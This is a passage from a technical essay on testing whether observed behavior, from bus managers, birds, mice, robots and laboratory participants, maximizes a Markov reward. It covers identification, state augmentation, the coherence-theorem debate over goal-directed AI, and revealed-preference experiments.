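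If the 49 percent is changed to 48 and the transitions stay the same, the difference in log odds between the first two states rises from 0.04 to 0.08. But for the new data, no discount factor below 1 produces a difference of more than about 0.044, so the model has no solution, whereas it had two at 49 percent. A hypothesis can therefore be testable even when the data don't identify the reward.

The conclusion depends heavily on which restriction the observer chooses. Magnac and Thesmar had earlier proposed the restriction that the difference in value between two plans is the same in two states. In the first plan, the agent takes some action now, the reference action next, and the best actions after that. The second plan is the same except that the agent also takes the reference action now. Under this restriction, the equation is always linear in γ. The data with 48 percent satisfy it at γ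 = 0.72, although they violate the restriction on rewards. Abbring and Daljord object that few real situations give a reason to believe the difference is the same in both states.

Several restrictions make a stricter test than one, because a single discount factor has to satisfy all of them. In a simulation by Abbring and Daljord, discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 satisfy the first restriction, while 0.07 and 0.90 satisfy the second. Only the true value, 0.90, satisfies both. They then add sampling noise to the choice probabilities, too little to show up at two decimal places. The solutions become 0.16 and 0.91 for the first restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the second. No discount factor now satisfies both, so an observer who ignored the noise would reject a true model. Allowing for the noise, Abbring and Daljord keep every discount factor from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91.

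### Two environments and random choices

The observer can also compare two groups of people who have the same rewards but face different transitions. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, suggest retirement decisions as an example, because income changes over time in different ways for different groups of workers. For models with two actions and K states, they show that the choice probabilities under one set of transitions give K linear equations in the 2K unknown rewards. One group's choices are therefore not enough to determine the rewards, but adding a second group's choices can be.

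The same equations provide a test. Two groups give 2K equations, but adding a constant to every reward changes none of them, so only 2K − 1 combinations of the rewards matter. The choice probabilities must therefore satisfy at least one equation whatever the rewards are.

The corridor has two states, so the builders' work produces one such equation. To find it, we write the formula for the rewards that fit before the work and again for those that fit after it, set the two equal, and eliminate the values. With γ = 1/2, this gives

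3 · [L₁(dock) − L₂(dock)] = log [π₂(junction) / π₁(junction)] − log [π₂(dock) / π₁(dock)]

The subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the work, π is the frequency of going left, and L is the logarithm of the odds of going left. Before the work, the robot went left 80 percent of the time at the junction and 90 percent at the dock. Its behavior afterwards at the junction determines what it must do at the dock:

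| Left at the junction after the work | Left at the dock after the work |
|---|---|
| 80% | 90.0% |
| 60% | 90.9% |
| 20% | 93.5% |

If the share of left turns at the junction falls to 60 percent, part of the attraction of going left must have been that it led to the dock. Now that both exits lead there, the junction is a better place to be, and the robot leaves the dock for it slightly more often. If the robot instead goes left 60 percent of the time at the junction and 80 percent at the dock, no single reward explains its behavior in both corridors. Such tests can require a lot of data because the differences are small. Telling 90.9 percent from 90 percent takes about 4,000 visits to the dock.

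The count that gave 55 equations for the environments of Rolland and colleagues works for any number of states |S| and actions |A|, if the observer knows the discount factor and the scale of the shocks. Two environments have 2|S|(|A| − 1) free choice probabilities, and at most |S||A| − 1 numbers in the reward affect them. A shared reward therefore imposes at least

2|S|(|A| − 1) − (|S||A| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 2) + 1

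equalities. For two actions, the number is 1, as in the corridor.

The count is a minimum because some rewards may have no effect on behavior in either environment. Rawat and Rust report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if their transitions differ enough. The count is then exact. If the transitions are the same, there are more equalities, |S|(|A| − 1), but they only require the agent to behave the same way in both environments.

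An unknown quantity can remove an equality that the choice frequencies would otherwise have to satisfy. If the observer doesn't know the discount factor γ, a robot whose frequency at the junction falls to 60 percent can have any frequency between 90.0 and 91.3 percent at the dock, because each corresponds to some value of γ. An unknown shock scale σ removes no equality if it is the same in both environments, because only the ratio of rewards to σ affects choices.

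### What field data leave open

The second bus manager, who replaced 10, 25 and 50 percent of engines, failed the test under certain assumptions. We can change each assumption to see how much it contributed to the failure.

**The distribution of the shocks.** If the difference between the two shocks is spread evenly over an interval instead of following from the Gumbel curve, differences in Q-values are proportional to differences in frequencies. In units of the interval's width, the left side of the equation becomes 0.15 and the bracket 0.156, so a discount factor of 0.96 fits, although only the unobserved distribution of the manager's shocks has changed.

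Norets and Tang examined this problem in Rust's bus model. They generated choice probabilities with extreme value shocks and asked which rewards could explain them if the observer didn't know the shocks' distribution. Some of the estimates that fit were five times the true values, even under Rust's assumption that costs rise linearly with mileage. Without that assumption, some differed from the true values by a factor of more than a thousand. Predictions of how choices would respond to a change were much more stable, at least for most mileages.

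The assumption that each period brings a fresh shock is easier to check. If half of all managers always replace an engine in the middle band and the other half never do, the overall frequency is 50 percent, but each manager's last decision predicts the next. If shocks were fresh, the last decision wouldn't help predict the next once we knew the mileage. Data that follow individuals can therefore refute this assumption in a single environment without refuting the Markov reward. Magnac and Thesmar show that if we instead allow for two hidden types of people, the behavior of one type becomes almost arbitrary, and the observer needs further assumptions to recover either type's rewards.

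**Beliefs.** The model assumes that people know the true transition probabilities. Suppose the second manager wrongly believes that a bus in the low band has an even chance of staying there for another period. Running a low-mileage bus then looks more attractive, and maximizing a Markov reward with a discount factor of 0.95 explains all three replacement rates.

Observers can sometimes infer beliefs, but only if they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong. The study assumes a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. It infers players' beliefs about their chances from the directions of their serves, and attributes their suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. An observer who let the reward vary could instead have explained the same serves by a taste for serving in certain directions.

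Many researchers set the discount factor γ to a plausible value, such as 0.95, instead of estimating it. This can make behavior fail the test when it would pass with another value. The first manager, for example, passed with a discount factor of 0.89 but would fail with 0.95. Leaving γ free avoids this mistake but makes the test weaker.

Rawat and Rust (August 2026) conclude that nobody can recover both rewards and beliefs without strong assumptions that are hard to verify, but they are more optimistic about prediction. Work from 2021 and 2026 proves that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data, so an observer can test those predictions without deciding which reward is right.

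Field experiments provide such tests. A researcher estimates the reward from a control group, predicts how people will behave under changed conditions, and compares the prediction with a treatment group. Rawat and Rust report that this method predicted behavior successfully in a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin and in a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang. The 2026 study followed readers of fiction published in episodes and assumed that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on. The log-probability reward would have fitted the control group perfectly in either study, but it predicts that people choose exactly as before when only the transitions change.

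## What the observer counts as the state

The bus manager's state was a mileage band. Another observer might have added the season or the manager's previous decision, and the same replacements would then have counted as choices in different states. The refutations so far require two choices to share a reward because they are made in the same state, so each refutation depends on how the observer describes the state. With a more detailed description, the reward has more adjustable numbers and fewer choices have to agree.

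### Adding the past to the state

On the grid of nine cells, no Markov reward makes "keep moving in the same direction" exactly optimal from every cell, because the reward in a cell can't depend on how the agent got there. If the state also includes the agent's last move, each cell becomes five states, one for each direction of the last move and one for an agent that hasn't moved yet. A reward of −1 for changing direction and 0 for everything else then makes the behavior optimal. All four directions tie on the first move, and after that only repeating the last move avoids the penalty. The wandering paths that had to be optimal when the state was only the cell now lose reward each time they change direction.

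Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), give a general method for this. One of their examples is an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee, but only if someone asked for it first. They write such a reward as a list of statements about the past, each worth a certain number of points, using terms such as "previously", "at some time in the past" and "since". The method then attaches a label to each original state that sums up the relevant history. The expanded environment must meet three conditions:

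- Each original state has one version for an agent that starts there and so has no history.
- Transitions keep their probabilities. If an action leads from one state to another 30 percent of the time, it leads from each version of the first state to exactly one version of the second, also 30 percent of the time.
- The reward in a labeled state equals the reward that the agent's history would have earned.

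Any policy for the expanded environment then has the same value as the corresponding history-dependent policy in the original environment, and standard methods can find the best policy.

The method finds the labels by working backwards from each statement to what must have been true one step earlier. Suppose a robot earns a point for being at a desk if a light was green two steps before. The robot is either at the desk or not, and the light is either green or red, which makes four original states. Every label has to record whether the light was green one step ago, because the next reward may depend on it. At the desk, the label also has to record whether the light was green two steps ago, because the present reward depends on that. Away from the desk there is no reward now, so this second fact doesn't matter. The two desk states therefore need four versions each and the other two need two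 each, which makes 12 states if every state can follow every other. Bacchus and colleagues work through an abstract version of this example and get the same number.

The expanded environment can be much larger. If the reward depends on the light n steps ago, the label has to record the light at each of the last n steps, which takes 2ⁿ labels, or 1,024 for ten steps. But some rewards that depend on the whole past need very little memory. A reward for ever having visited the desk adds only one yes-or-no fact to the label.

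Designers can use this to compute good policies. It also means that when behavior seems to rule out maximizing a Markov reward, it may show only that our observer left something out of the state, such as the color of the painter's first shutter.

### When the state is the whole history

The observer could also put everything that has happened into the state. Bowling and colleagues give the reward that results. For any utility function u over histories, the reward for a step t after a history h is

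r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If we add up these rewards without discounting over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is the utility of the run minus that of the empty history. For the painter, the first shutter earns 0, and the second earns 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward can require a complete memory of the past.

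If an agent's state is its whole history, it never faces the same state twice in a run, because the history grows with every step. Any deterministic behavior is then a stationary policy, which the indicator reward strictly rationalizes. If runs can end, it is safer to give 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it than to give 1 and 0, because an agent that earns a point at every step might gain by departing from the policy to prolong the run. For the robot that alternates between left and right at the junction, some reward now makes alternating strictly best, because the junction after a left turn and the junction after a right turn are different states.

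Random behavior is still an exception, because tossing a coin can't be strictly better than both of the actions it decides between. The owner's cycle of preferences between delivering, patrolling and waiting can still refute the hypothesis, but only if "delivering" is the same outcome in both comparisons. If the history includes the option the owner turned down, delivering instead of patrolling and delivering instead of waiting are two different outcomes, so the preferences no longer form a cycle.

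### Does this make the hypothesis trivial?

Rohin Shah's objection, that any behavior maximizes the expectation of some utility function, relies on this construction. The argument he opposed, as quoted in *There are no coherence theorems*, starts from the claim that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources. Some readers concluded from it that a sufficiently capable system must pursue goals.

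Shah argues that the theorems leave out a premise, that the system cares about outcomes. In a world without chance, the classical axioms require little more than transitive preferences, and a single observed history can't violate transitivity, so even a robot that only twitches satisfies them. Shah isn't claiming that advanced AI will be safe, or even that it will have no goals, but anyone who expects goals has to argue for them separately, for example on the grounds that people will want to build systems that achieve things. He accepts that utility maximization is a substantive claim for an observer who knows what the system would have done in other circumstances.

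The obvious reply is to limit what the utility may depend on. Richard Ngo examines this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, using the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The trip makes no sense if the traveler cares only about where they are and how much money they have, but if they care about whole histories, they may simply enjoy round trips. Limiting utility to states therefore rules out some behavior.

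Ngo finds two problems with the limit. First, it excludes reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read their book in each of the next thousand years, and the state of the world may never show whether this has happened. Second, the traveler never really returns to the same state, because they are a little older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the trip. An observer who calls the trip inconsistent has decided that these differences don't count, and no theorem justifies that decision. Ngo later added a note that he stood by the broad thrust of the essay but was no longer confident that his two definitions, preferences over states and preferences over histories, were useful.

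Another way to limit the utility function is to group histories together. Two histories count as different outcomes only if some process that shapes agents, such as training or natural selection, would distinguish them. No such process distinguishes one exact pattern of a robot's random twitches from another, so the utility function can't single out a pattern, and the twitching robot can at most be indifferent.

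Ronny Fernandez penalizes complexity instead. He agrees that the twitching robot maximizes some utility function, but says that treating it as a maximizer is a bad way to predict it. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world, assigns a utility to every possible future and picks the best. He counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior treats it as a utility maximizer. The choice of programming language changes the comparison by no more than a fixed amount. Shah objects to the related idea that a system has goals if treating it that way is *our* best means of predicting it. He replies that many people predict their laptop best by assuming it wants something, but this gives them no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

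In a third reply, published by AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that an agent that cares about outcomes but pursues them inconsistently loses some of what it cares about, so it has a reason to become more consistent. Her argument assumes that the agent already cares about outcomes, which is the premise Shah says is missing.

Shah is right about what behavior alone can establish, and the indicator reward proves it. But that reward only restates the policy. For 20 successive choices between two actions, it needs an entry for each of 1,048,575 possible histories, and it makes no prediction that the policy doesn't make. The replies add assumptions about which states are distinct or which rewards are plausible. With such an assumption, the hypothesis can fail, as long as the observer commits to the assumption before seeing the behavior.

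### Bees, jays and hunger

Experimenters can ask people whether they saw a difference between two situations. With animals, experimenters have to decide this themselves, and biologists have disagreed about these decisions.

Sharoni Shafir (1994) gave honeybees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of nectar. A deeper flower takes more effort, so a bee has to trade one quality against the other. Some of the bees' preferences formed cycles. Thomas Waite (2001) tested gray jays, which store food, with raisins at different distances inside a tube. The birds chose between three options in pairs:

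| Option | Raisins | Distance into the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 28 cm |
| Middle | 2 | 42 cm |
| Far | 3 | 56 cm |

The jays preferred near over middle and middle over far, but not near over far. This is impossible if each option has a fixed value. Payoff shocks don't explain it either, because under the softmax an animal chooses the more valuable option more often.

Shafir took his results as evidence that bees compare options with each other instead of valuing each one separately. A simple comparative rule would also produce a cycle in the jays' choices. If a jay takes the nearer option when the amounts differ by one raisin, but the larger amount when they differ by two, it chooses near over middle, middle over far, and far over near.

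Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik (2004) objected that such experiments may change the animal's state. An experimenter can explain a choice to a person, but an animal has to learn the options through repeated experience, and it may eat more during training with some options than with others. They tested this on starlings. Adding an inferior third option changed the birds' choices between the other two, an effect that researchers had taken as a sign of irrationality, but only when the birds' states differed between the conditions.

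Hunger might produce the jays' pattern. Each step from near to middle to far adds one raisin and 14 cm. Suppose going farther into the tube is dangerous, and a well-fed jay will go up to 12 cm farther for each extra raisin, while a hungry jay will go up to 16 cm. A well-fed jay then prefers near to middle and middle to far, because each extra raisin is 14 cm farther. A hungry jay prefers far to near, because it will go up to 32 cm farther for two extra raisins and they are only 28 cm farther. If the birds were hungrier during the tests of near against far, a single reward that depends on hunger would explain all three choices.

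Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer (2007) showed that an optimal animal can violate transitivity even when it is equally hungry at each choice. If today's options are likely to be there tomorrow, an option the animal doesn't take now can still serve as insurance against bad luck later.

In our own example, an animal chooses between the same two food sources on each of two days. It starves if it finds nothing on either day. Its reward is 1 per seed plus 20 for surviving.

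- The *safe* source always gives one seed.
- The *fair* source gives one seed with probability 0.8.
- The *risky* source gives three seeds with probability 0.5.

The table gives the expected total reward for each choice on the first day, if the animal chooses as well as possible on the second.

| Pair on offer | First choice and its value | Alternative and its value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and fair | Safe: 22.00 | Fair: 21.80 |
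| Fair and risky | Fair: 21.36 | Risky: 20.65 |
| Risky and safe | Risky: 22.75 | Safe: 22.50 |

The best choices form a strict cycle, although the animal is equally hungry each time. The risky source beats the safe one because an animal that finds nothing today can fall back on the safe source tomorrow. When the alternative is the fair source, the animal can't rely on a meal tomorrow, so it avoids the larger risk today. A single Markov reward explains these choices if the state includes the pair on offer. An observer who leaves the pair out of the state will conclude that the animal is irrational.

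An experimenter can distinguish these explanations from a comparative rule by removing what they depend on. To test for hunger, the experimenter gives the animals the same amount of food before every choice. To test for insurance, they draw the next day's pair at random, so that today's pair doesn't help predict it, and give the animals time to learn this. In the example, the values on the first day are then 22.3 for safe, 22.0 for risky and 21.8 for fair, whatever the other option is, and the cycle disappears. If an animal follows a comparative rule, the cycle remains in both tests. The starling experiment shows that controlling for hunger can remove an apparent irrationality, but not that hunger caused the cycles in bees and jays.

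### Beliefs as part of the state

The last test requires the animals to learn, and learning changes how an agent should act. Suppose a mouse gets two pulls and can choose lever a or lever b each time. It knows that lever b gives a pellet 52 percent of the time. It knows nothing about lever a, so it considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely.

On the first pull, lever a gives a pellet with probability 1/2. If it does, the mouse should raise its estimate for the next pull to 2/3 and pull a again. If it doesn't, the mouse should lower its estimate to 1/3 and switch to b, which gives a pellet with probability 0.52. Starting with a therefore gives an expected 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.667 + 0.5 · 0.52 ≈ 1.09 pellets over the two pulls, against 1.04 for starting with b. So the mouse should start with a, even though b is slightly more likely to give a pellet on the first pull.

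The state has to include the mouse's belief, which we can calculate here from its starting belief and the pellets it has received. An observer who records only that the mouse is in the box sees two different actions in the same state and concludes that the levers are equally good, even though each choice was strictly best given what the mouse believed at the time.

If the observer doesn't know the starting belief, the hypothesis again becomes very hard to refute. A mouse that keeps pulling lever a after a hundred failures may have started out convinced that a huge reward comes after a hundred and one pulls. Ngo argues that for any limited record of behavior, some strange starting belief makes every action in it look best. Requiring a "reasonable" belief would solve this, but there is no agreed definition of reasonable.

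An observer who knows the agent's utility can conclude more from its actions, even without knowing what the agent has learned. Strack and Taubinsky report that, for this case, De Oliveira and Lamba (2021) showed that some course of learning explains the agent's actions exactly when the agent could not have raised its expected payoff by systematically changing them.

### Changes of mind

The evidence on self-control is also affected by what people learn between making a plan and carrying it out. In a 1998 study by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance. When they were unexpectedly allowed to change their choice on the day, only about 20 percent chose a healthy one. Many economists treat this as a classic case of time inconsistency, in which people's later preferences conflict with their earlier ones.

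Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that consistent people could produce these numbers. Suppose that on the day, a person has an 80 percent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. The other 20 percent of the time, the person has eaten too much and prefers the healthy snack by 5. Before knowing which it will be, the person should plan to have the healthy snack, since 0.2 · 5 − 0.8 · 1 = 0.2 is positive. The person will then switch to the unhealthy snack four times out of five.

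Suppose 35 percent of participants are in this position, and the other 65 percent already know how they will feel. A fifth of the second group, or 13 percent of all participants, choose the healthy snack in advance. Across both groups, 48 percent choose the healthy snack in advance and 20 percent choose it on the day. Nobody switches from unhealthy to healthy.

The paper's main theorem gives the exact conditions under which such data refute the hypothesis that a person is a time-consistent expected utility maximizer. It applies when the options lie on a line and preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favorite point and likes options less the farther they are from it on either side. If the observer knows how the person ranked all the options in advance, the data refute the hypothesis only if there is a pair of options whose ranking the person always reverses later.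 Someone who plans to do half of a job today and half tomorrow can change the plan nine times out of ten to put off more work and still be consistent, because the tenth occasion may have mattered more when they made the plan.

For other kinds of preferences, the proof uses refutation certificates. A contradiction consists of two lotteries over the options, one better under every utility function that fits the plan and the other better under every utility function that fits the later choices. Strack and Taubinsky show that no such pair exists if each option has some chance of being the favorite later. The softmax gives every option such a chance, so it cannot produce a refutation of this kind.

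Researchers often go further and estimate the strength of present bias with a number β, which multiplies the weight of everything after today. A consistent person has a β of 1, and a lower value means a bias toward the present. Strack and Taubinsky consider a person who plans to split a job equally between two days but, when the first day arrives, does 45 percent of it on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The estimate of β depends on what the person learned about how hard each day's work would be:

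| How difficulty varies | What the person knows on the first day | β if cost is effort squared | β if cost is effort cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on each day | Both days | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The second day's equals the first day's times a random factor | Both days | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| The second day's changes more than in proportion to the first day's | First day only | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| The second day's changes less than in proportion to the first day's | First day only | 0.56 | 0.15 |

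All eight combinations fit the data perfectly. The first row corresponds to the usual method of estimation. The data contain no information about which row is right, because they don't include what the person knew.

Strack and Taubinsky solve this by pricing the options in something whose value doesn't change between the two dates, such as money in the distant future. Suppose a unit of utility is worth a dollar. On the day, the person in the snack example would pay $5 for the healthy snack a fifth of the time and would have to be paid $1 to take it the rest of the time, so in advance they should be willing to pay the average, 20 cents. If they would pay a dollar in advance, their preferences are inconsistent, even though their choices of snack are the same.

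### Testing the recorded state

An observer can check part of the description of the state without knowing the reward. If the recorded state is Markov, the past doesn't help predict the next state once we know the present state and action.

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 150. If it was 130 an hour ago, it will probably keep rising, but if it was 170, it will probably keep falling. The previous reading helps predict the next one, so the current reading alone isn't a Markov state. A state that includes both readings may be.

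*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, by Shi and colleagues, turns this idea into a statistical test. One model predicts the next state from the present state and action, and another works backwards to predict the earlier state. If the present contains everything relevant, the two models' errors should be unrelated. In the example, the errors are strongly related: when the present reading is 150 and the earlier one is 20 below its average for that reading, the next is 20 above, and the reverse also holds. The test uses many functions of the readings, not just the readings themselves, because two quantities can be related without rising or falling together. Using models in both directions also makes the test less sensitive to errors in either one.

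If the state fails the test, the observer adds the previous reading, then the one before that, until the test no longer detects a problem. Shi and colleagues applied the method to data from people with type 1 diabetes and found that the most recent measurements were not enough. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023) later developed a version for time series that uses neural networks to model the distributions.

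A state can pass this test and still be unsuitable for explaining behavior. For example, a state that omits the color of the painter's first shutter passes, because only the painter's *reward* depends on that color, and the observer can't see the reward.

The observer can run a similar test on the choices, which are visible, by checking whether the amount a jay ate in the past hour helps predict which of two fixed options it takes. If the amount does help, a reward that ignores hunger can explain the jay's choices only if it makes the two options equally good. Adding hunger to the state may then reveal a strict preference. But an observer who keeps adding variables until the behavior fits will eventually include the whole history in the state, and then any deterministic behavior fits. One safeguard is to choose the state using half of the animals and then test for a shared reward on the other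 half.

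## Experiments on people and machines

The tests so far end in a pass or a fail, and a single mistake can turn a pass into a fail. Someone who makes 45 choices in one sitting may misread an interest rate once, which tells us little about what they want. Experimenters therefore also measure how far a person's choices are from passing, and how often random choices would pass.

### Scoring a near miss

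For shopping, the usual score is the *efficiency index*, which Afriat proposed in 1973. GARP compares each purchase with every bundle that would have cost no more. To compute the index, we compare each purchase only with bundles that would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and find the largest e that leaves no forbidden cycle. Choices that satisfy GARP score 1. Gauthier (2021), in *Robust Inference on Discount Factors*, interprets the shortfall from 1 as the share of income the shopper wasted.

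Suppose a shopper buys (10, 20) at prices (1, 2) for $50, when (12, 18) would have cost $48. Later the two prices swap, and the shopper buys (12, 18) for $42, when (10, 20) would have cost $40. The alternatives would have cost 96 and 95.2 percent of what the shopper spent. If e is just below 0.96, the first purchase no longer reveals a preference and the cycle disappears, so the shopper scores 0.96. The earlier shopper, who bought (1, 2) and then (2, 1) for $5 each when the other bundle would have cost $4, scores 0.8.

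The index can be lenient because it counts only the smallest percentage saving in each cycle. A shopper who could have saved 4 percent on one purchase in a cycle and 50 percent on the other also scores 0.96. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) instead divides the total savings in a cycle by the total spending. If the two purchases cost the same, this gives 27 percent.

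A decision process has no budget to shrink, but we can directly measure how much return the behavior loses. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, score a reward by the best return attainable under it minus the return the agent's behavior earns. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. Under a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, the loss is 0.01. If the reward for the muffin is 0 instead, the loss is 1. Neither reward makes the muffin the best choice, but the first describes the person much better.

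One of their proofs shows that a single choice can change the result of the yes-or-no test. Suppose an agent starts in one of a million equally likely states and chooses once between two actions. The reward is restricted so that the first action gives the same amount θ in every state and the second gives nothing. If the agent always takes the first action, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 fits exactly, and an observer who hasn't checked every state can't tell which case applies. But with θ = 1, that exception lowers the agent's average reward by only a millionth of a point, and a modest sample of choices is enough to show that the loss is small.

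Lazzati and colleagues score one reward at a time. To test whether behavior maximizes some permitted reward, we need the smallest loss across all of them. Take the controller with a gain of 1.5, which no quadratic cost of the permitted form makes optimal. Its relative loss is smallest under the cost that counts only control. Starting from a deviation of 1, its total cost is then 2.25, while a gain of 2 brings the deviation back to zero at a cost of 2. So under every permitted cost, at least 11 percent of the controller's total is avoidable. A gain of 1.9 also fails Kalman's test, but its smallest loss is only 0.3 percent.

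If the reward may take any value for each state and action, the smallest possible loss is always zero, because a constant reward makes all behavior equally good. Fixing the scale of the rewards doesn't solve this. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, so that the loss can't be reduced by shrinking all the rewards, but they point out that a constant reward still meets these requirements.

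A known incentive does solve the problem, because it gives the score a unit and indifference can't bring the score down to zero. The mouse described earlier pulled lever b when the experimenter offered a food pellet for pulling a, and pulled a when the pellet was for b. If the pellet is worth p, the mouse's losses are r(a) + p − r(b) on the first occasion and r(b) + p − r(a) on the second. They add up to 2p whatever the levers are worth, so under any fixed reward the mouse gave up at least one pellet per choice on average.

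The observer also has to know where the rejected actions would have led. Lazzati and colleagues give an example in which the agent always takes an action that leads to a worthless state, and nobody has seen where the other action leads. If it leads to the same state, the agent's loss is 0, and if it leads to a better one, the loss is 1. More recordings of the same behavior can't show which is true, so Lazzati and colleagues propose reporting the smallest and largest losses compatible with what the observer has seen.

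### How easily random choices pass

A high score means little if almost anyone would get it. The standard check, which Echenique and colleagues credit to Stephen Bronars (1987), is to simulate people who pick points at random on their budget lines and measure the share who fail the test. That share is the test's *power* against random choice.

Suppose a shopper has two budgets of $5, one at prices (1, 2) and the other at prices (2, 1). The budget lines cross where the shopper buys 5/3 of each good. The purchases violate GARP only if the bundle chosen from each budget is also affordable under the other. A third of each line meets this condition, so a shopper who chooses at random violates the axiom with probability 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9, or about 11 percent, which is the power of the test. If one budget contains the other, no shopper can violate the axiom. An experimenter who wants a powerful test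 therefore needs many budgets that cross.

Random choice is easy to detect, though. A test that detects everyone who chooses at random may still miss people who follow a simple rule unrelated to maximizing, or who maximize something other than what the experimenter had in mind.

### Consistent rankings

Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested whether people's choices fit a consistent ranking. The participants were 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel, which let the researchers compare choices in the experiment with facts about the participants' lives. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that a fair draw would decide which account paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one decision to the next, so the budget lines crossed.

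The average efficiency index was 0.881, which means we would have to shrink a typical participant's budgets by about 12 percent to remove all the violations from their choices. Simulated participants who chose at random scored much lower. An increase of one standard deviation in the score went with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. The researchers controlled for other explanations, such as differences in income and education, and concluded that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions.

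This is evidence only about whether a participant's choices fit a consistent ordering. GARP allows any utility function that increases with the amounts in the two accounts, including functions that treat the accounts differently despite their equal probability or that violate expected utility. A participant with a score of 1 may therefore not be maximizing a Markov reward, which corresponds to a linear utility over lotteries. The accounts also paid out only once, so nobody had to consider how one decision would affect the next.

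### Discounted utility in the laboratory

Choices over time allow a stricter test. In a 2012 experiment by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger, 97 people each made 45 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between an earlier and a later payment of money. The earlier payment came on the same day, after a week or after five weeks, and the later payment came 35, 70 or 98 days after the earlier one. Tokens were usually worth more at the later date, at rates that varied between decisions. A 2016 experiment by Carvalho, Meier and Wang used the same design with 1,060 members of an American internet panel, who each made 12 decisions about how to divide $500.

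Echenique and colleagues applied their exact condition for discounted utility, and the conditions for weaker models, to both datasets. All the models assume concave utility. The table gives the share of people whose choices fit each model without error.

| Model | 2012 experiment | 2016 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting | 29.9% | 21.0% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic discounting | 29.9% | 22.2% |
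| One utility, with weights that fall over time | 39.2% | 27.8% |
| One utility, with any weight for each date | 42.3% | 29.9% |
| A separate utility for each date | 51.6% | 43.3% |

An exponential discounter maximizes a Markov reward that depends on current consumption, so the first row of the table is the closest these experiments come to testing our hypothesis. At least seven in ten people failed that test. About half failed even the weakest model, which allows the reward to change from one date to another, so the way they discount the future doesn't explain their failure.

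None of 10,000 simulated random choosers passed any of these tests. Echenique and colleagues also created 10,000 artificial participants by drawing each choice from a different, randomly selected real participant, and none of the artificial participants passed either. So the people who did pass were almost certainly following some rule.

Of the 29 people in the 2012 experiment whose choices fit exponential discounting, 24 took nothing at the earlier date whenever waiting earned interest. Echenique and colleagues prove that anyone who does this passes the test for exponential discounting. These choices could come from maximizing a reward of one point per dollar with no discounting, or from a habit of picking the larger total. They also make sense for someone who can save and borrow outside the laboratory, whether they prefer to spend now or later. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence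 about how these 24 people value consumption over time.

The test is also much worse at detecting some other kinds of behavior than at detecting random choice. Echenique and colleagues simulated 10,200 people who each had a bias toward or against the present, and so weren't exponential discounters. When they had to choose in whole tokens, as the real participants did, 6,913 (68 percent) still passed the test for exponential discounting. Nearly half never split their tokens between the two dates, and all-or-nothing choices reveal little about a person's exact tastes.

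Almost all of the simulated people passed the quasi-hyperbolic test, and about a third fit that model but not exponential discounting. In the real 2012 data, no participant fit the quasi-hyperbolic model but not the exponential one. This is some evidence against many participants being exact quasi-hyperbolic discounters, but it isn't strong, because the simulation used an evenly spaced grid of possible tastes, not those of a real population. The result also depends on how long "the present" lasts. If it includes payments within the next week, three participants fit the quasi-hyperbolic model but not the exponential one.

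### Discounted utility in the supermarket

An observer of household purchases sees only one life per household, but many goods at each date. Martin Browning worked out the condition for this case in 1989, and Gauthier applied it to scanner data. The condition assumes that households foresee future prices and can save and borrow freely. A household that discounts exponentially then plans its spending so that an extra dollar, after adjusting for interest, is equally useful whenever it arrives. Afriat's inequalities let λ, the value of an extra dollar, differ freely between purchases, but Browning's condition fixes every λ once we choose the discount factor.

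Gauthier gives an example that satisfies GARP but fails the stricter condition. The prices below are in the money of the first period.

| Period | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Bundle in a cheaper plan | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 7 | (3, 6) | 9 |
| 2 | (2, 5) | (1, 2) | 12 | (4, 3) | 23 |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (3, 6) | 24 | (1, 2) | 8 |
| *Total* | | | *43* | | *40* |

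The cheaper plan contains the same three bundles in a different order. A household that doesn't discount the future gets the same total utility from either plan, so it should have taken the cheaper one and spent the remaining $3. An impatient household has even more reason to do so, because the cheaper plan moves the best bundle to the beginning. We know that (3, 6) is the best because it contains more of both goods than (1, 2) and the household bought it when (4, 3) would have cost less. So no discount factor of 1 or below can explain the purchases. GARP can't detect this mistake because it compares only what the household could have bought within each period.

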